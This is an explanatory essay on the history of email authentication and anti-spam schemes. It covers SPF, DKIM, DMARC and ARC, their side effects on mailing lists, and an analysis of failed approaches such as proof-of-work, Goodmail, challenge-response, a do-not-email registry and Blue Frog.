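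One of the bank's notices has the From address alerts@bank.example. The mailing company puts its own domain, mailer.example.net, on the envelope, and the domain in the DKIM signature is news.bank.example.

| Route | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to Bob | Passes for mailer.example.net, not aligned | Passes for news.bank.example, aligned | Pass |
| Through Bob's university, unchanged | Fails | Passes, aligned | Pass |
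| Through a club's mailing list | Passes for the list's domain, not aligned | Fails | Fail |

In the third case, Bob is the treasurer of a club and has given the bank the address of the committee's mailing list. The list software adds "[Committee]" to the start of the subject line and a note about unsubscribing to the end of the body. Both hashes change, so the signature no longer matches. The list also puts its own address on the envelope, so SPF verifies the list's domain instead of the bank's. The message is genuine, but neither SPF nor DKIM now verifies the bank's domain, and the bank, through its DMARC record, asks every committee member's provider to reject it.

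### Was DMARC better, or just better connected?

Michael Thomas, who co-wrote the first DKIM standard, doubts that DMARC succeeded on merit. Thomas (2025) told a network operators' mailing list that SPF and DKIM each already had a policy mechanism, and said of DMARC's success, "my suspicion is it's mainly politics". Tom Ivar Helbekkmo replied that two independent checks interfere with each other. A server that obeys a strict SPF record may reject a forwarded message before DKIM can show that it is genuine, so something has to combine the two results.

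Helbekkmo's point is sound, and the second row of the table is an example of it, but it can't explain much of the difference in adoption between ADSP and DMARC. DMARC kept ADSP's worst fault, since a mailing list that edits messages breaks both, and ADSP had working software too. But ADSP lacked a group of large mailbox providers who had agreed to act on the records before anyone published them. If that is politics, Thomas is largely right. The reports were a technical improvement, though, and without them few companies with complicated mail systems would have risked a policy stricter than "none".

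### Yahoo and the mailing lists

DMARC's founders had mostly thought of it as protection for companies that send notices, and it works well for those companies. It is harder to make it work for ordinary people, who post to mailing lists and send mail through many different services. In April 2014, less than five months after the IETF retired ADSP, Yahoo published a "reject" policy for yahoo.com.

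Criminals had secretly collected information about who knew whom, and they were sending phishing messages to millions of people in the names of friends with Yahoo accounts. *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015) quotes a Yahoo executive who wrote that, after the company adopted a strict DMARC policy, "overnight" the forgeries "were nearly stopped in their tracks". AOL had the same problem later that month, adopted the same policy and reported the same result. Neither company published figures, but a large, sudden drop is believable because receivers that honoured the policy could refuse every message that forged a yahoo.com address.

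Levine learned of the change when a subscriber to his church's mailing list posted from a yahoo.com address and Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself rejected the message. His CircleID article *Yahoo Addresses a Security Problem by Breaking Every Mailing List* (2014) explained that the damage extended well beyond Yahoo's users. If a list removed any address that rejected five messages, five posts from Yahoo users would be enough to unsubscribe every member whose provider enforced DMARC, including Gmail users who had never written to the list.

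Mailbox providers rejected mail from Levine's lists, even though the lists had run for years without spam and had every technical feature a receiver could ask for. DMARC's supporters had argued that providers would make exceptions for mailing lists because they know which servers run them.

Yahoo had helped develop DMARC and, as far as Crocker (2014) could tell in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, understood exactly what would follow. Crocker was replying to network operators who assumed that Yahoo had made a mistake. When AOL said that it sincerely regretted the inconvenience to legitimate senders, Hale (2014), in *AOL Mail updates DMARC policy to 'reject'*, replied "No they don't." Yahoo probably acted for the reason Grooten (2014) gave in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, that too few people still used mailing lists for Yahoo to put them ahead of stopping abuse on that scale.

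Levine thought Yahoo could have stopped the fakes at its own servers. That would have protected Yahoo's users, who Levine understood to be the targets. It would not have protected their friends at Gmail or Hotmail, because only those providers could refuse forged messages sent to their own customers. So Yahoo had a reason to ask other providers for help. But Yahoo and its users got the benefit, while volunteers who ran mailing lists for churches and folk dancers did the repairs.

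Levine observed more generally in the same article that every mail security system, DMARC included, has "an implicit model of the way mail is delivered" that doesn't quite match reality. SPF's model left out forwarding, and the model behind ADSP and DMARC left out lists that edit messages. In each dispute, critics pointed to the legitimate mail that didn't fit, and supporters expected forwarders to adapt or receivers to make allowances. The large receivers did make allowances for SPF, so forwarded mail mostly got through, but many of them obeyed DMARC policies, and the lists had to change.

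### Workarounds, and ARC

Levine first suggested that list owners suspend posting by yahoo.com addresses, tell Yahoo users to open an account elsewhere, or alter the software to replace a yahoo.com address in the From line with something like "Address redacted". Spam Resource's *Run an email discussion list?* (2014) described a gentler version of the last option, which became common. If the poster's domain has a "reject" policy, the software changes the From line so that a message from Al Iverson appears to come from "Al Iverson via DISCUSSIONLIST" at the list's own address. The message then aligns with the list's domain and passes DMARC.

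The list passes the check by removing the author's address, which is a strange result for a system meant to make the From address trustworthy. Removing the address also makes it harder to reply privately. Alessandro Vesely, commenting under Levine's article, recalled that engineers had discussed the same trick as a remedy for ADSP and decided that it would cause more problems than it solved. Vesely noted that DMARC had more momentum than ADSP ever had.

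The more ambitious repair was ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), which the IETF published as an experiment in 2019. A mailing list that uses ARC checks each message on arrival, before editing it, and records the results in a new header. It then signs the edited message and adds a second signature to seal the record. When the message fails DMARC at Bob's provider, the provider can check the sealed record, see that the message passed when it reached the list, and deliver it.

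The seal proves who made the statement but not that the statement is true. A spammer could set up a "mailing list", forge a message from the bank and seal a false record that it had passed. Bob's provider therefore has to decide whether it trusts the list, and if it does, it could have made an exception for the list without ARC. ARC still gives the provider more information, because even an honest list sometimes passes on a forgery, but it doesn't help a small list that the provider has never heard of.

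In 2019, Carpenter (2019), in *DMARC [was "Father of e-Marketing"]* reported that mail from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, had landed in the spam folder because a historians' mailing list had made it fail DMARC. The incident prompted Crocker to call ARC a "snap-on" enhancement and say it would be interesting to see whether it helped. Seven years later, Herr and Levine wrote that mail developers had tried for a decade to let lists leave the From line alone, but that none of their methods, including ARC, had become widely used. Rewriting the From line is now "firmly established", and list operators treat it "as a fact of life".

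### From option to requirement

In 2022 Gmail started to require some form of authentication on all mail sent to its users. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages those users received fell by 75%. Google announced stricter rules for bulk senders in the same post, on 3 October 2023, and Yahoo announced matching rules at the same time. MediaPost later quoted Kumaran, a Gmail product manager, as saying that threats were increasing and that generative AI would accelerate them.

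The rules took effect in February 2024. Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, and the From address must align with at least one of them. They must also publish a DMARC record, but a policy of "p=none" is enough. The same rules set the complaint limits.

Google enforced the rules gradually. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* reported that Google first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the mail that broke them, so that senders could find the problem and try again. Google began rejecting some of this mail in April 2024, then stepped up enforcement in November 2025 with both temporary and permanent rejections. Mail without DMARC alignment risks rejection or the spam folder. A sender without a DMARC record mainly loses Google's help with delivery problems, although Google also lists a temporary error for a missing record. Mailing lists and forwarders don't need alignment,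 but Google says their messages must carry ARC headers.

In October 2024 Google reported that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion that year, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, which cites Forbes. If both figures cover the same period, Gmail users received about 143 billion such messages instead of about 408 billion. If Google counted the same way in 2022, the two falls together removed about 91% of the unauthenticated mail that Gmail had been getting.

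These numbers don't measure spam, because newsletters and spammers alike reduced the count of unauthenticated messages by adding signatures. Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so 265 billion equals about 18 days of blocked messages. The figures do show that senders obey a large mailbox provider much faster than they follow a recommendation. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

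The formal standard came last. The 2015 version of DMARC was an informational document that the IETF had not endorsed as a standard. In May 2026, RFC Editor (2026) announced its replacement, RFC 9989, as a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. Levine, whose church list had broken in 2014, was one of RFC 9989's two editors.

Some of the new text seems to be a response to Yahoo. Under it, domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "reject". Owners who still want to should first spend at least a month on "none" and another on "quarantine" and compare the reports. Receivers must not reject a message solely because the sender's domain has a "reject" policy. Herr and Levine admit that few receivers make allowances for mailing lists and that no advice in the document is likely to change this. IETF standards are voluntary, and by 2026 the large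 providers had been following their own practices for twelve years.

### How many domains take part

Academic scans of the million most popular websites found DMARC records at about 1% of domains in 2015 and about 5% in early 2018. On 14 August 2026, the security company Palisade looked up 99,300 of the 100,000 leading web domains and found records at 58.1%. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports that 64.0% of the domains with records asked receivers to quarantine or reject messages that failed the check. Some of the rise comes from the choice of domains, because the 2026 list covered more prominent sites, which tend to be better run, but that could not account for a rise from 5% to 58%.

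About 37 of every 100 domains in Palisade's scan publish a DMARC policy of enforcement, 21 publish "none" and 42 have no DMARC record. Some of the 42 may never send mail, but fraudsters can still forge their names, and those domains could publish "reject" without risking any legitimate mail.

Some owners of domains with a "none" policy are reading their reports and fixing their mail before they move to a stricter policy, while others stopped at Google's minimum. Valimail complained that most marketers had rushed to meet the letter of the rules by publishing "p=none" with no address for reports, which gives neither receivers nor the owner any information. In Palisade's scan, 20.7% of the domains with DMARC gave no address. Even if all of them also published "none", they would make up a little over half of the "none" group, so Valimail's "most" was either an exaggeration or has become less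 true since 2024.

After Palisade adjusted for domain popularity, 89.4% of domains using Microsoft 365 published DMARC, compared with 80.6% of those using Google Workspace. Chenard warns that the choice of provider may not have caused this difference. Larger and more cautious organisations may prefer certain products.

### What still gets through

DMARC stops only the unauthorised use of an exact domain in the From address. The bank's "reject" policy has no effect on a fraudster who registers bank-alerts.example, publishes correct SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, and writes to the bank's customers. Every check passes because the message does come from bank-alerts.example. Herr and Levine explicitly exclude visually similar domains from DMARC's scope, as well as the display name, the free text that appears beside or instead of the address.

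Overly broad SPF records are another weak point, because a spammer who rents a server at the bank's hosting company may pass SPF with alignment. Someone who steals an employee's password can also send mail that passes, because DMARC checks the domain and not which person at bank.example sent the message.

Spammers can also authenticate their own mail, as they did with SPF. According to Herr and Levine, a DMARC pass means only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain's name, and implies nothing about the message or the owner. A receiver can safely apply the domain's reputation to a message that passes, but shouldn't hold a failed message against the domain, since someone else may have sent it.

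The criminals who forged yahoo.com addresses in 2014 could therefore have continued much of their scam. They knew who was friends with whom, so they could have opened a free account anywhere, set its display name to the name of a victim's friend, and sent the same message with a valid signature from the free provider. Many phone mail programs show only the display name, so victims using them would have seen the same sender name as before.

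## Which anti-spam ideas failed, and why?

In January 2004, when SPF was still new, Microsoft chairman Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. He described three ways for a stranger to show that a message was worth reading: answer a question that only a person could answer, have the sending computer do some computation, or put some money at risk. None of them became a normal part of email. A national list of people who wanted no spam and an attempt to swamp spammers with complaints did not become normal parts of email either.

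### Proof-of-work

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each message. The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997. Before Alice's computer sends a message to Bob, it writes a short text containing Bob's address, the date and a counter. It hashes the text and checks whether the result begins with enough zeros. If not, it changes the counter and tries again. Getting twenty binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, and each extra zero doubles the work. Bob's computer can check the resulting "stamp" with a single hash. A spammer can't reuse the stamp for anyone else, because it contains Bob's address.

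Making a sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message was an attractive idea because it needed no bank or central authority. An ordinary sender would never notice a ten-second puzzle running in the background, but a spammer with one PC would need almost four months to send a million messages.

But computers differ in speed, so a puzzle that took a fast PC ten seconds could take a handheld organiser an hour. Microsoft's Penny Black project worked on puzzles that depend on fetching data from memory, because memory speeds vary less between machines. With the best of these puzzles, the slowest machines took about four times as long as the fastest.

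In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, a paper presented in May 2004 and revised that September, security programmer Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge calculated how long the puzzle should take. The revised version starts from estimates of 72.4 billion emails a day, 65% of them spam. That leaves about 25 billion legitimate messages, sent from about 260 million computers, or roughly 100 each. Laurie and Clayton subtracted 40% for mailing lists, which could not solve a puzzle for every subscriber, and arrived at 60 messages per computer per day.

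"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work first considered a spammer who buys computers. A PC cost up to $1 a day, including its purchase price. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, so a PC had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even, and a puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per message would hold it to that number. But puzzles would make spam scarcer and raise its price, perhaps back to an earlier peak of 0.1 cents. Advertisers could afford that price, because if 0.003% of recipients bought, each sale would cost $33 in messages, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents, a spammer with 100 PCs could cover their costs and earn $100 a day in wages by sending only 2,000 messages from each. The puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds to hold each PC to that number.

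Next they supposed that spammers had hijacked a million PCs. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail, each hijacked PC could send no more than 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve. They then compared both limits with a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammer buys PCs | Spammer hijacks a million PCs |
|---|---|---|
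| Daily limit per computer | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with the average of 60 | 33 times, or 8 for slow computers | 4 times |
| Customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the limit in some hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a hijacked PC can solve puzzles all night, while many people turn on a computer, send their mail and turn it off.

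The first column may be too pessimistic. Researchers later measured a response rate about 300 times lower than 0.003%, and advertisers with so few buyers could not have paid close to 0.1 cents. The second column doesn't depend on prices, only on the number of hijacked PCs, which was a guess. By one of Laurie and Clayton's estimates, a recent virus had infected three million machines. With that many, the limit would fall to 83 messages a day, barely above what an average computer sent.

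Back (2004, in *Proof-of-work analysis*) objected that the calculation ignored a milder plan, which required a proof-of-work stamp only on a first message to someone. Most people write mainly to people they already know, so few of their messages would need a stamp. Laurie (2004) replied in the same thread that the paper tested only pure proof-of-work and that such additions brought "lots of complications". The September revision explicitly limits its conclusion to schemes in which every message carries a puzzle.

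Liu and Camp (2006), both at Indiana University, made a fuller reply in *Proof of Work can Work*. They accepted the inputs from the May version but let the difficulty depend on the sender's reputation. In their simpler model, a new IP address must solve a 350-second puzzle for each message. After fourteen messages without spam, the puzzle drops to 10 seconds, but one message flagged as spam brings back the long puzzle for the next fourteen. They assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of good mail. In their simulation, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

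The arithmetic works, but most of the reduction in spam comes from the filter. The same inputs give 32 billion spam messages and 25 billion legitimate ones a day. A filter that catches 99% of the spam lets through 320 million messages, equal to 1.3% of the volume of legitimate mail, which is close to Laurie and Clayton's target without any puzzles. The puzzles would cut the remaining spam by a factor of more than a hundred, but only after everyone who sends mail had installed new software.

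On CircleID, John Levine discussed the Indiana paper and still held that "on a net full of zombies, proof of work doesn't work" (a zombie is a hijacked PC). He added that Dwork had agreed when they met at a conference. Clayton recalled in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that Dwork was positive about the idea when he debated her at the first of those conferences, in 2004, so she may have changed her mind later. SpamAssassin gave credit for Hashcash stamps for years, but hardly any mail programs made them, and its developers eventually dropped the feature.

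Proof-of-work did succeed in Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in 2009. Computers race to find a hash with enough zeros, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the shared record and earns new coins. People making payments don't have to solve the puzzle, so it can be extremely hard. Bitcoin's software also raises the difficulty as computers get faster.

Since 2025 some websites, many of them belonging to open-source projects, have used a program called Anubis to slow down scrapers, software that copies pages in bulk, often to train AI. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a short puzzle before the page loads. A site can use it even if no other site does. A human visitor solves one puzzle and then browses for days without another, but a scraper that appears as a new visitor for every page has to solve one each time. Well-funded scraper operators can easily afford the extra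 computing, so Anubis works best against crude scrapers.

### Paid email

The simplest form of paid email is a stamp of about a cent per message. In their talk slides, Laurie and Clayton put the cost at $91 billion a year for legitimate mail alone. Gates preferred a refundable payment, which the recipient would collect only if the message was unwelcome, so friends could write to each other for free while spammers paid nearly every time. But every sender would need an account, and spammers who hijacked a PC would be spending its owner's money.

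Goodmail Systems, launched in 2003, did not need everyone to join because it sold its service, CertifiedEmail, only to large senders. Goodmail vetted each sender and charged it between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message (Lager, 2006, *AOL and Yahoo! Will Charge Bulk Senders*). The sender's server added a signed token to each message. Participating mailbox providers checked the token and let the message past their spam filters, with its images and links intact and a blue ribbon beside it, in return for a share of the fee. Senders had to promise to write only to people who had agreed to receive their mail, according to the Associated Press's *Yahoo, AOL to charge some e-mail senders* (2006).

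AOL and Yahoo announced in February 2006 that they would use the service, and protests began at once. By EFF's count, more than 500 organisations joined a coalition against it and more than 300,000 people signed petitions. EFF feared that email would become less and less reliable for charities and small businesses that couldn't pay. *AOL, Yahoo Challenge Email Neutrality*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, pointed out that a provider that sells exemptions from its filter gains by making the filter too strict. The post still concluded that AOL and Yahoo should be free to try the service, since dissatisfied customers could switch providers.

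The investor Esther Dyson defended the plan in the New York Times. According to Benton's *You've Got Goodmail*, she argued that senders should pay for mail and be responsible for working out who wants it, and she expected Goodmail or a successor to eventually refund fees on welcome messages.

In *How Bad is Goodmail?* (2006), Levine wrote that both sides had misunderstood Goodmail. AOL's and Yahoo's press releases claimed it would stop spam, which he called silly because spammers would ignore it. He also thought it would not replace free mail, since joining cost about $10,000 and a penny per message was perhaps a hundred times what an ordinary newsletter cost to send. It made sense only for mail such as bank statements, where the alternative was a paper letter at 50 cents or more.

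There was a real need for something like this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited a finding that internet providers blocked or filtered 17% of the mail people had asked for. At that rate, a company that paid a quarter of a cent on each of a million requested messages would spend $2,500 to rescue 170,000 of them, or about 1.5 cents each. But the price per rescued message rises as filters improve. If they lost only 3%, the same $2,500 would rescue 30,000 messages at about 8 cents each.

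Goodmail failed mainly because businesses that mailed responsibly didn't need its certification, according to Word to the Wise's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011). Filters had improved, and good senders increasingly reached the inbox on their reputation. At one point Goodmail struggled to get some senders to use the service even for free. EmailKarma, an industry blog, also blamed the technology, which many senders found too complicated to install. Yahoo withdrew in early 2010 and moved Goodmail's customers to its free list of approved senders. Goodmail closed in February 2011 after talks with a buyer collapsed, Netimperative reported.

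Dreymann (2009) explained in *CertifiedEmail* that Goodmail had designed its own signatures because no existing ones suited it at the time, but had already replaced them with DKIM, a free standard.

Refundable postage does exist on LinkedIn, where users pay for credits to write to strangers and get a credit back when a stranger replies. LinkedIn owns the whole system, and everyone in it already has an account.

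### Challenge-response

A challenge-response system holds mail from unknown senders until they answer an automatic query. If Alice writes to Bob for the first time, she gets a reply asking her to click a link or type the letters in a distorted picture. When she does, Bob's system delivers her message and adds her to his list of approved senders. By 2003, free software such as TMDA and start-ups such as Mailblocks did this, and Earthlink offered it to its customers that year.

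Challenge-response worked well for the person using it. Spammers rarely answered the challenges, because they had sent from forged addresses or could not spare the time, so almost no spam got through, however cleverly it was worded. A user could install it alone and benefit the same day. It also told senders that their messages were waiting, whereas a filter might have dropped the mail in a spam folder that the recipient never opened.

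Spammers forged real people's addresses, so most of the queries went to strangers who had never written to Bob. X, whose mailbox Cormack and Lynam studied, would have sent out up to 150 queries a day. Some of the strangers reported this unwanted automatic mail as spam, which damaged the reputation of the server that sent it. Luce's polite rejection notices had the same problem.

Challenge-response also held up legitimate mail. An airline's booking system couldn't click a link, so tickets and receipts sat in the queue until Bob checked it. Mailing lists couldn't answer either, and some challenge-response systems sent their queries to everyone on the list. If Alice also used challenge-response and her software was poorly designed, it held Bob's query and sent him one of its own, so neither her email nor his query arrived.

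SPF and DKIM partly fixed challenge-response filtering, because a system could limit its challenges to senders whose domain it had verified. But by then large providers could use the same verified domain to look up the sender's reputation without sending a challenge. None of them made challenges the default for incoming mail, and the method survives in a few small paid services.

Mailing lists use the same mechanism when they email a new subscriber a confirmation link, but they send only one email per sign-up, usually to someone who is expecting it. Apple's and Google's phones can now also ask an unknown caller for a name and a reason for calling before they ring. The phone asks during the call itself, so a caller who fakes a number can't divert the question to an innocent person.

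### A national do-not-email registry

The proposed email registry was modeled on the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of American telephone numbers that telemarketers must not call. By the end of May 2004, that list held more than 61 million numbers, and 92% of people who had signed up told a pollster that they got fewer calls. Senator Charles Schumer and others wanted a similar list for email, and the CAN-SPAM Act ordered the FTC to plan one. The five commissioners voted unanimously to advise Congress against it (FTC, 2004).

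The main objection in the FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) is that honest marketers could not obey the list without finding out who was on it. Suppose a marketer submits 1,000 addresses and gets back 900 that it may write to. The other 100 must be registered, so a spammer who submits the same list learns that those 100 work. Storing the registry as hashes would stop a thief from reading it, but anyone could still hash an address and look for a match.

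Sending email was nearly free, but working addresses were still worth paying for because filters detected senders who wrote to many dead addresses. The FTC expected about 300 million registrations, worth $3 million at a cent each. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it would urge all 42 million of its subscribers not to sign up.

A second design listed whole domains, which was safe because domains are already public, but it did little more than repeat rules that internet providers had already published and spammers ignored. Britain had required marketers to get individuals' consent since December 2003, yet spam rose from 54.9% of British email that month to 60.1% the following April. In a third design, marketers would send mail through an approved forwarding service that never revealed the list. Spammers would have avoided the service by disguising their mail as personal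 messages, and routing all email through it to stop them would have created a single point of failure for email nationwide.

The National Consumers League supported the registry because it thought that heavy penalties would deter misuse and that spammers had little to gain from people who had formally refused their mail. An anti-spam lawyer also supported it, arguing that it would make violations easy to prove. The FTC replied that the difficulty was finding the spammers, not proving violations. One large internet provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only about 2.6 million of them to anyone. It found enough evidence to sue or formally warn 91 senders, at an average of 133 hours of legal work each. Telephone companies, by contrast, record where each call comes from for billing.

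Meng Wong, SPF's author, told eWeek that without accountability the registry would be "more like a do not break into my house list". The FTC proposed waiting for a working authentication standard and then checking whether spam was still a serious problem, and it never set up a registry.

### Blue Frog

Two years later Blue Security, an Israeli start-up, ran a registry much like the one the FTC had rejected, and punished spammers who ignored it. Customers reported their spam using the company's free program, Blue Frog. The company then wrote to the spammer, the advertised website and the internet provider, asking them to remove its customers from their lists. If nobody did, it sent customers' computers a script that visited the advertised site and asked to opt out, using the order form if the site offered no other way. Blue Security had about half a million customers, so a site could receive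 hundreds of thousands of requests at once.

In *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds*, Singel (2006) quoted Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy official in the Clinton administration who had joined Blue Security's advisory board. Swire said that one spam message produced one opt-out request, "exactly what Can-Spam gives me the right to do". Anne Mitchell, who ran an institute on spam policy, thought that filling in order forms with complaints broke computer crime laws. Others compared the method to a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a site with traffic until it stops working (Redmond Channel Partner, *Blue Security Shuts Down Anti-Spam Service*, 2006). Blue Frog also had to be right about who was responsible for the spam, because a spammer could advertise a rival's website and cause half a million computers to send it complaints.

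Blue Security said that six of the ten largest spam operations had agreed to clean their lists. The Washington Post, quoted in *Spammers Win One* (Schneier, 2006), mentioned only "a handful" that complied. Even if all six did, they removed only Blue Security's customers from their lists, so the members were protected but the spammers lost little.

The spammers who refused to remove Blue Security's customers from their lists were more dangerous. Starting on 2 May 2006, one who used the name PharmaMaster flooded the company's servers from a botnet and sent a burst of spam to some of its customers. Blue Security distributed its list in hashed form, but spammers could run their own lists through its cleaning tool and see which addresses disappeared, as the FTC had warned. Cutts explained in *Goodbye, Blue Frog?* how they could also test guessed addresses against the hashes.

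When customers could no longer reach its home page, Blue Security posted a message on its old blog, hosted by the blogging service TypePad. The attackers then flooded TypePad, taking down thousands of other people's blogs. The flood also hit Tucows, which hosted hundreds of thousands of websites and mail servers. Blue Security claimed that PharmaMaster had also got its site blocked inside the internet's main networks, but one network expert found this hard to believe, according to IDG's *Antispam Firm Blue Security Says Was Victim of Attack* (2006). Levine told IDG that it was irresponsible for a company under attack to point its traffic at others.

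Blue Security gave up on 17 May. "I cannot go ahead and rip up the internet to make Blue Security work," its chief executive, Eran Reshef, told Singel. Within minutes of the company's farewell message, its site went down again, along with thousands of others (Krebs, 2006, *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down*). Volunteers planned an open-source successor (Virus Bulletin, 2006, *Blue Frog croaks but may rise again*), but it never became a working replacement.

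Reshef concluded that only governments and large internet providers could shut down the criminal networks behind spam, and some of them later did. In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled several of the largest botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight, then took several months to return to its previous level.

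## What separated the successes from the failures?

Critics spotted flaws in all the anti-spam schemes early, so having flaws can't explain which ones failed. The table scores twelve schemes on seven features that recur in their histories, with the five successes listed first and the seven failures after them.

| Scheme | First adopter gains | Uses existing systems | Large providers gain | Tolerates errors | Who pays for errors | Open to all | Feedback to deployers |
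|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian filters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The filter's user | Yes | Yes |
| Sender reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Small senders | Partly | Yes |
| SPF | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Senders of forwarded mail | Yes | No |
| DKIM | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody | Yes | No |
| DMARC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mailing lists | Yes | Yes |
| Sender ID | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Domains with SPF records | No | No |
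| ADSP | No | Yes | Yes | No | Mailing lists | Yes | No |
| Proof-of-work | No | No | No | No | Heavy senders | Yes | No |
| Goodmail | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Recipients | No | Unclear |
| Challenge-response | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Strangers | Yes | Partly |
| Do-not-email registry | No | No | No | No | People on the list | Not applicable | No |
| Blue Frog | No | Partly | No | No | Wrongly accused websites | No | Partly |

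The schemes differed in whether they helped the first adopter before anyone else joined. One person could install a Bayesian filter or a challenge-response program and benefit that day, as could one server that used a blocklist. Goodmail's first customers reached AOL's inboxes, and DMARC's founders had recruited the receivers in advance. SPF, Sender ID and DKIM score "partly" on this measure because they did nothing until some receivers checked them, though a few large ones soon did. Hardly any receiver acted on ADSP. A Hashcash stamp earned at most a small credit from SpamAssassin, spammers would have ignored the registry, and Blue Frog needed many users before its complaints hurt anyone.

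Most of the schemes ran on existing mail servers and DNS. DKIM required new signing software on servers, Goodmail required senders to install its technology, and Blue Frog required customers to install a program. Proof-of-work needed new software on nearly every sender's computer, and the registry needed a national database.

Large providers gained from filters and reputation because their customers saw less spam. SPF, Sender ID and DKIM gave them names to attach reputations to, DMARC and ADSP offered them a way to reduce forgeries, and Goodmail paid them. Proof-of-work would have required them to refuse unstamped mail that their customers wanted. Challenge-response made their servers send queries to strangers, and the registry and Blue Frog had no benefit for them.

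A scheme tolerates errors if a wrong verdict does limited damage that someone can undo. Bayesian filters put doubtful mail in a folder, large receivers treated an SPF or Sender ID failure as one clue among several, and a broken DKIM signature counted no more against a message than a missing one. Mail without Goodmail's token went through the ordinary filter. Reputation, DMARC and challenge-response score "partly" because users can recover some misjudged mail but not all of it. Domains using ADSP's strictest setting asked receivers to discard mail that failed its check, and pure proof-of-work would have rejected anything without a stamp. Nobody could take back a leaked registry or half a million complaints sent to the wrong website.

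Under every scheme, errors harm someone, and often it isn't the person who made them. CircleID's *Your SPF Record Can Break Without Anyone Touching It* describes domains whose SPF records failed because an outside supplier had changed its own record. If Goodmail certified a bad sender, recipients got junk that had skipped the filter.

Anyone could build a Bayesian filter, SPF, DKIM, DMARC, ADSP, Hashcash or a challenge-response program. Reputation systems are only partly open, because the method is public but providers keep their data private. Microsoft's licence restricted Sender ID, and Goodmail and Blue Frog were each run by a single company.

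Users correct Bayesian filters, "report spam" clicks correct reputation scores, and DMARC gives domain owners daily reports. Challenge-response users can check the queue for wanted mail, and Blue Security could see which spammers cleaned their lists. SPF, DKIM, Sender ID and ADSP gave domain owners no reports of their own, and proof-of-work and the registry had no feedback mechanism either.

No single feature in the table separates the successes from the failures. Large providers gained from all five successes, but also from Sender ID, ADSP and Goodmail. However, every success helped large providers, tolerated errors at least partly and was at least partly open, and no failure had all three features. Engineers most often mention a gain for the first adopter, but that feature separates the groups less well than expected. Two failures, Goodmail and challenge-response, had it, while two successes,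 SPF and DKIM, had it only in part.

### Why ADSP failed

ADSP is the hardest case to explain. Publishing a record was as easy as for SPF, one domain could do it alone, and the software existed. Allman, Fenton and Delany, who worked for Sendmail, Cisco and the large mailbox provider Yahoo, wrote the final standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Author Domain Signing Practices (ADSP)* (2009). Yet when the lead developer of OpenDKIM, a widely used free DKIM program, asked operators in 2013 whether they used ADSP, only about six replied. They either didn't check it or did nothing with the result, although one let its users filter on it, according to a message in the IETF discussion.

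Receivers had little reason to check ADSP records. An SPF pass helps them recognise good senders, but an ADSP record was useful only for discarding mail, and a provider that discarded a genuine message would get the complaint. The companies with most to gain from ADSP also had an alternative. According to the IETF notice that retired it, the assurances it was meant to provide generally came through private channels, as PayPal's did.

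DMARC, which Spam Resource (2025) describes as ADSP's replacement and to some extent its descendant, also failed fewer genuine messages, because a message passes on either SPF or DKIM. If forwarding breaks SPF for 5% of a bank's genuine mail and something else independently breaks DKIM for 2%, ADSP, which relied on DKIM alone, would fail 20,000 messages in a million, while DMARC would fail 1,000. This calculation doesn't hold for mailing lists, but a bank seldom writes to them.

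### What theories of adoption predict

Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared eight groups of internet technologies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF. They concluded that early success depends mainly on meeting a real need and on incremental deployment, meaning that early adopters benefit before the rest of the internet joins. Open specifications and free software decide between rivals that are otherwise similar, and good design matters little at first. Their example of a poor design that succeeded is WEP, an early encryption system for wireless networks. It misused its cipher but spread anyway because there was no alternative and each network could switch it on independently. Multicast, a way of sending one stream to many receivers, needed support from every router along the way and never caught on across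 the wider internet.

The email cases mostly fit this pattern. SPF and Sender ID were similarly useful and easy to adopt, but SPF was open, and it won. Woodhouse's technical criticism of SPF was largely correct but made little difference to the outcome. Proof-of-work and the registry offered nothing to early adopters.

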